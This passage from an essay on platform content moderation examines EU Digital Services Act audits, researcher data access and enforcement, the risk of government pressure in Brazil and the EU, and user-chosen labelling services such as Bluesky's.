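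The DSA gives outsiders more access. Article 37 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand data and enter premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will do or justify doing nothing. But the platform pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. The law reduces this risk by barring fees that depend on the result and limiting how long one firm can keep auditing the same platform. Because an audit tests whether the company meets its legal duties, it may confirm that an appeals system exists without examining whether posts like the woman's should have stayed up.

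Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data to study risks to the EU, including risks to elections and free expression. They apply through a national regulator, which for most of the large American platforms is Ireland's. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for changes to it. This route opened only in October 2025, and it would not cover a study purely about Brazil. A separate provision covers data that is already public.

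The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta. Companies therefore have more to fear from the Commission than from Brazil's daily fines.

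Campaigners cannot compel anything, but they can define what to ask for. In the title of their July 2026 article, York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation demand that accountability "keep pace" with automation. The Santa Clara Principles, which the foundation helped to write and revised with other groups in 2021, are more specific. Under them, companies should publish the accuracy of their automated systems, including changes over time and differences between languages, and tell users when a state was involved in a removal. Accuracy figures for each language would have exposed the gap between Arabic and English in the example above.

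| Who checks | What they can force | What they can see | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | A decision on a post | Mainly what Meta supplies | A trust that Meta funds |
| DSA auditor | A response to the findings | Internal data and premises | The platform, which pays |
| Vetted researchers | Nothing | Data that a regulator approves | Their funders, whom they must disclose |
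| European Commission | Changes, and large fines | Internal records and explanations | Politicians appoint its leaders |
| Courts | Obedience to an order | What the parties file or the judge demands | The state, with varying independence |
| Campaigners and journalists | Nothing | Public posts, leaks and their own tests | Donors, members or readers |

People who can change a moderation decision often lack the access to know whether they should. They can work with the people who have the best access to the system but no power to change its decisions. For instance, a researcher could find that the system works less well in some languages than in others, and a regulator could then order the platform to close the gap.

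### When the state does the checking

State bodies hold most of the strong powers in that table, and governments have an interest in what people say about them. A company that fears a fine may change its moderation to please the officials who can impose it, even if no one orders it to remove a post.

Brazil gives reason for concern. Gullino (2026), in *Ministério da Justiça reforça artilharia contra Meta por atuação na eleição*, reports that while Lula was running for re-election, his own Justice Ministry suggested that federal prosecutors sue Meta. The ministry also wanted an audit of the algorithms before the runoff, according to Fontes (2026), in *Governo aciona MPF contra Meta e propõe multa de R$ 500 mil*. On the day Meta was fined, the Federal Police opened an inquiry into suspected foreign interference, including possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms. Lourenço (2026), in *Meta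 Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*, reports that the police were acting on an order from Supreme Court Justice Flávio Dino, who had been Lula's justice minister.

None of this shows that the complaint was false. The electoral court showed some independence by rejecting the larger fine and refusing to infer intent. But the orders gave Meta a strong incentive to avoid offending either campaign, and no comparable incentive to protect a citizen who criticised both.

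European officials can overstep too. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter warning Elon Musk about harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said afterwards that it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Whatever Breton intended, the letter is hard to distinguish from a threat about one politician's interview.

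The danger is smaller when the state asks for records rather than particular moderation decisions. It can request error rates in every language, or the same data about every candidate, without telling the company which posts to remove. Officials should publish each request, and the company should be able to contest it in court. Independent researchers, rather than a ministry, should examine the posts, so that a search for bias does not give the government a list of its critics.

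Even with these limits, a regulator can put some pressure on companies by choosing when to investigate and whom. But if nobody may demand records, the only account of a suspension like the one on 17 October comes from the company, which can change it the next day. Speech then depends on the preferences of the company's owners, who may also want to please a government.

### Letting people choose the filter

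Another approach is to give the moderator less power, so its mistakes matter less. Reddit's volunteers already set many of the rules for their own forums, and a person who dislikes one forum can join another. But their authority is limited. In 2023 thousands of forums closed temporarily to protest against new charges for outside software, and Reddit warned that it could replace moderators who kept them closed.

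Since 2024, Bluesky has let anyone run a labelling service, which attaches labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts and accounts. Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether each label should hide a post, put a warning over it or do nothing. Bluesky still runs its own moderation service, which users of its app cannot switch off, and can remove posts and accounts from the app.

Suppose one service labels every post that contains a slur, while another, run by members of the group the slur targets, applies clause 3. The woman's screenshot disappears only for people who chose to hide posts labeled by the stricter service. If 5% of her readers made that choice, a wrong label hides the post from that 5% instead of from all of them. Labels on Bluesky are also public, so outsiders can compare how two services treat the same posts, which they cannot do with posts a platform has deleted.

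Goyal and colleagues found that prompted models missed most of the comments that Reddit communities valued, which is a reason to let communities apply their own standards. But Majumdar and colleagues found that Bluesky's central system missed most of the unsafe posts in their test, so people who rely on the default may see much of what they hoped to avoid. Choice also takes effort, and if most users never change their settings, whoever sets the default keeps most of the power. A volunteer service may also lack the staff to hear appeals or cover a small language.

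Filters work best when the harm comes from seeing a post. Someone who finds swearing or gore upsetting can hide it without silencing anybody. They do little when the harm comes from what other people see. If the man publishes the woman's address, a filter can hide the post from her but not from the strangers who might turn up at her door. An intimate image shared without consent harms the person in it even if they never open the app, and a veiled call for transgender people to kill themselves is still dangerous even if some of them have blocked it.

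A common authority still has to decide on threats, private information and intimate images, because the people harmed by them never agreed to the filters that other readers use. The labelling services can handle ordinary rudeness. The woman's screenshot falls between the two, because readers can choose whether to see a slur, but the man named in the screenshot has no say in their choice.
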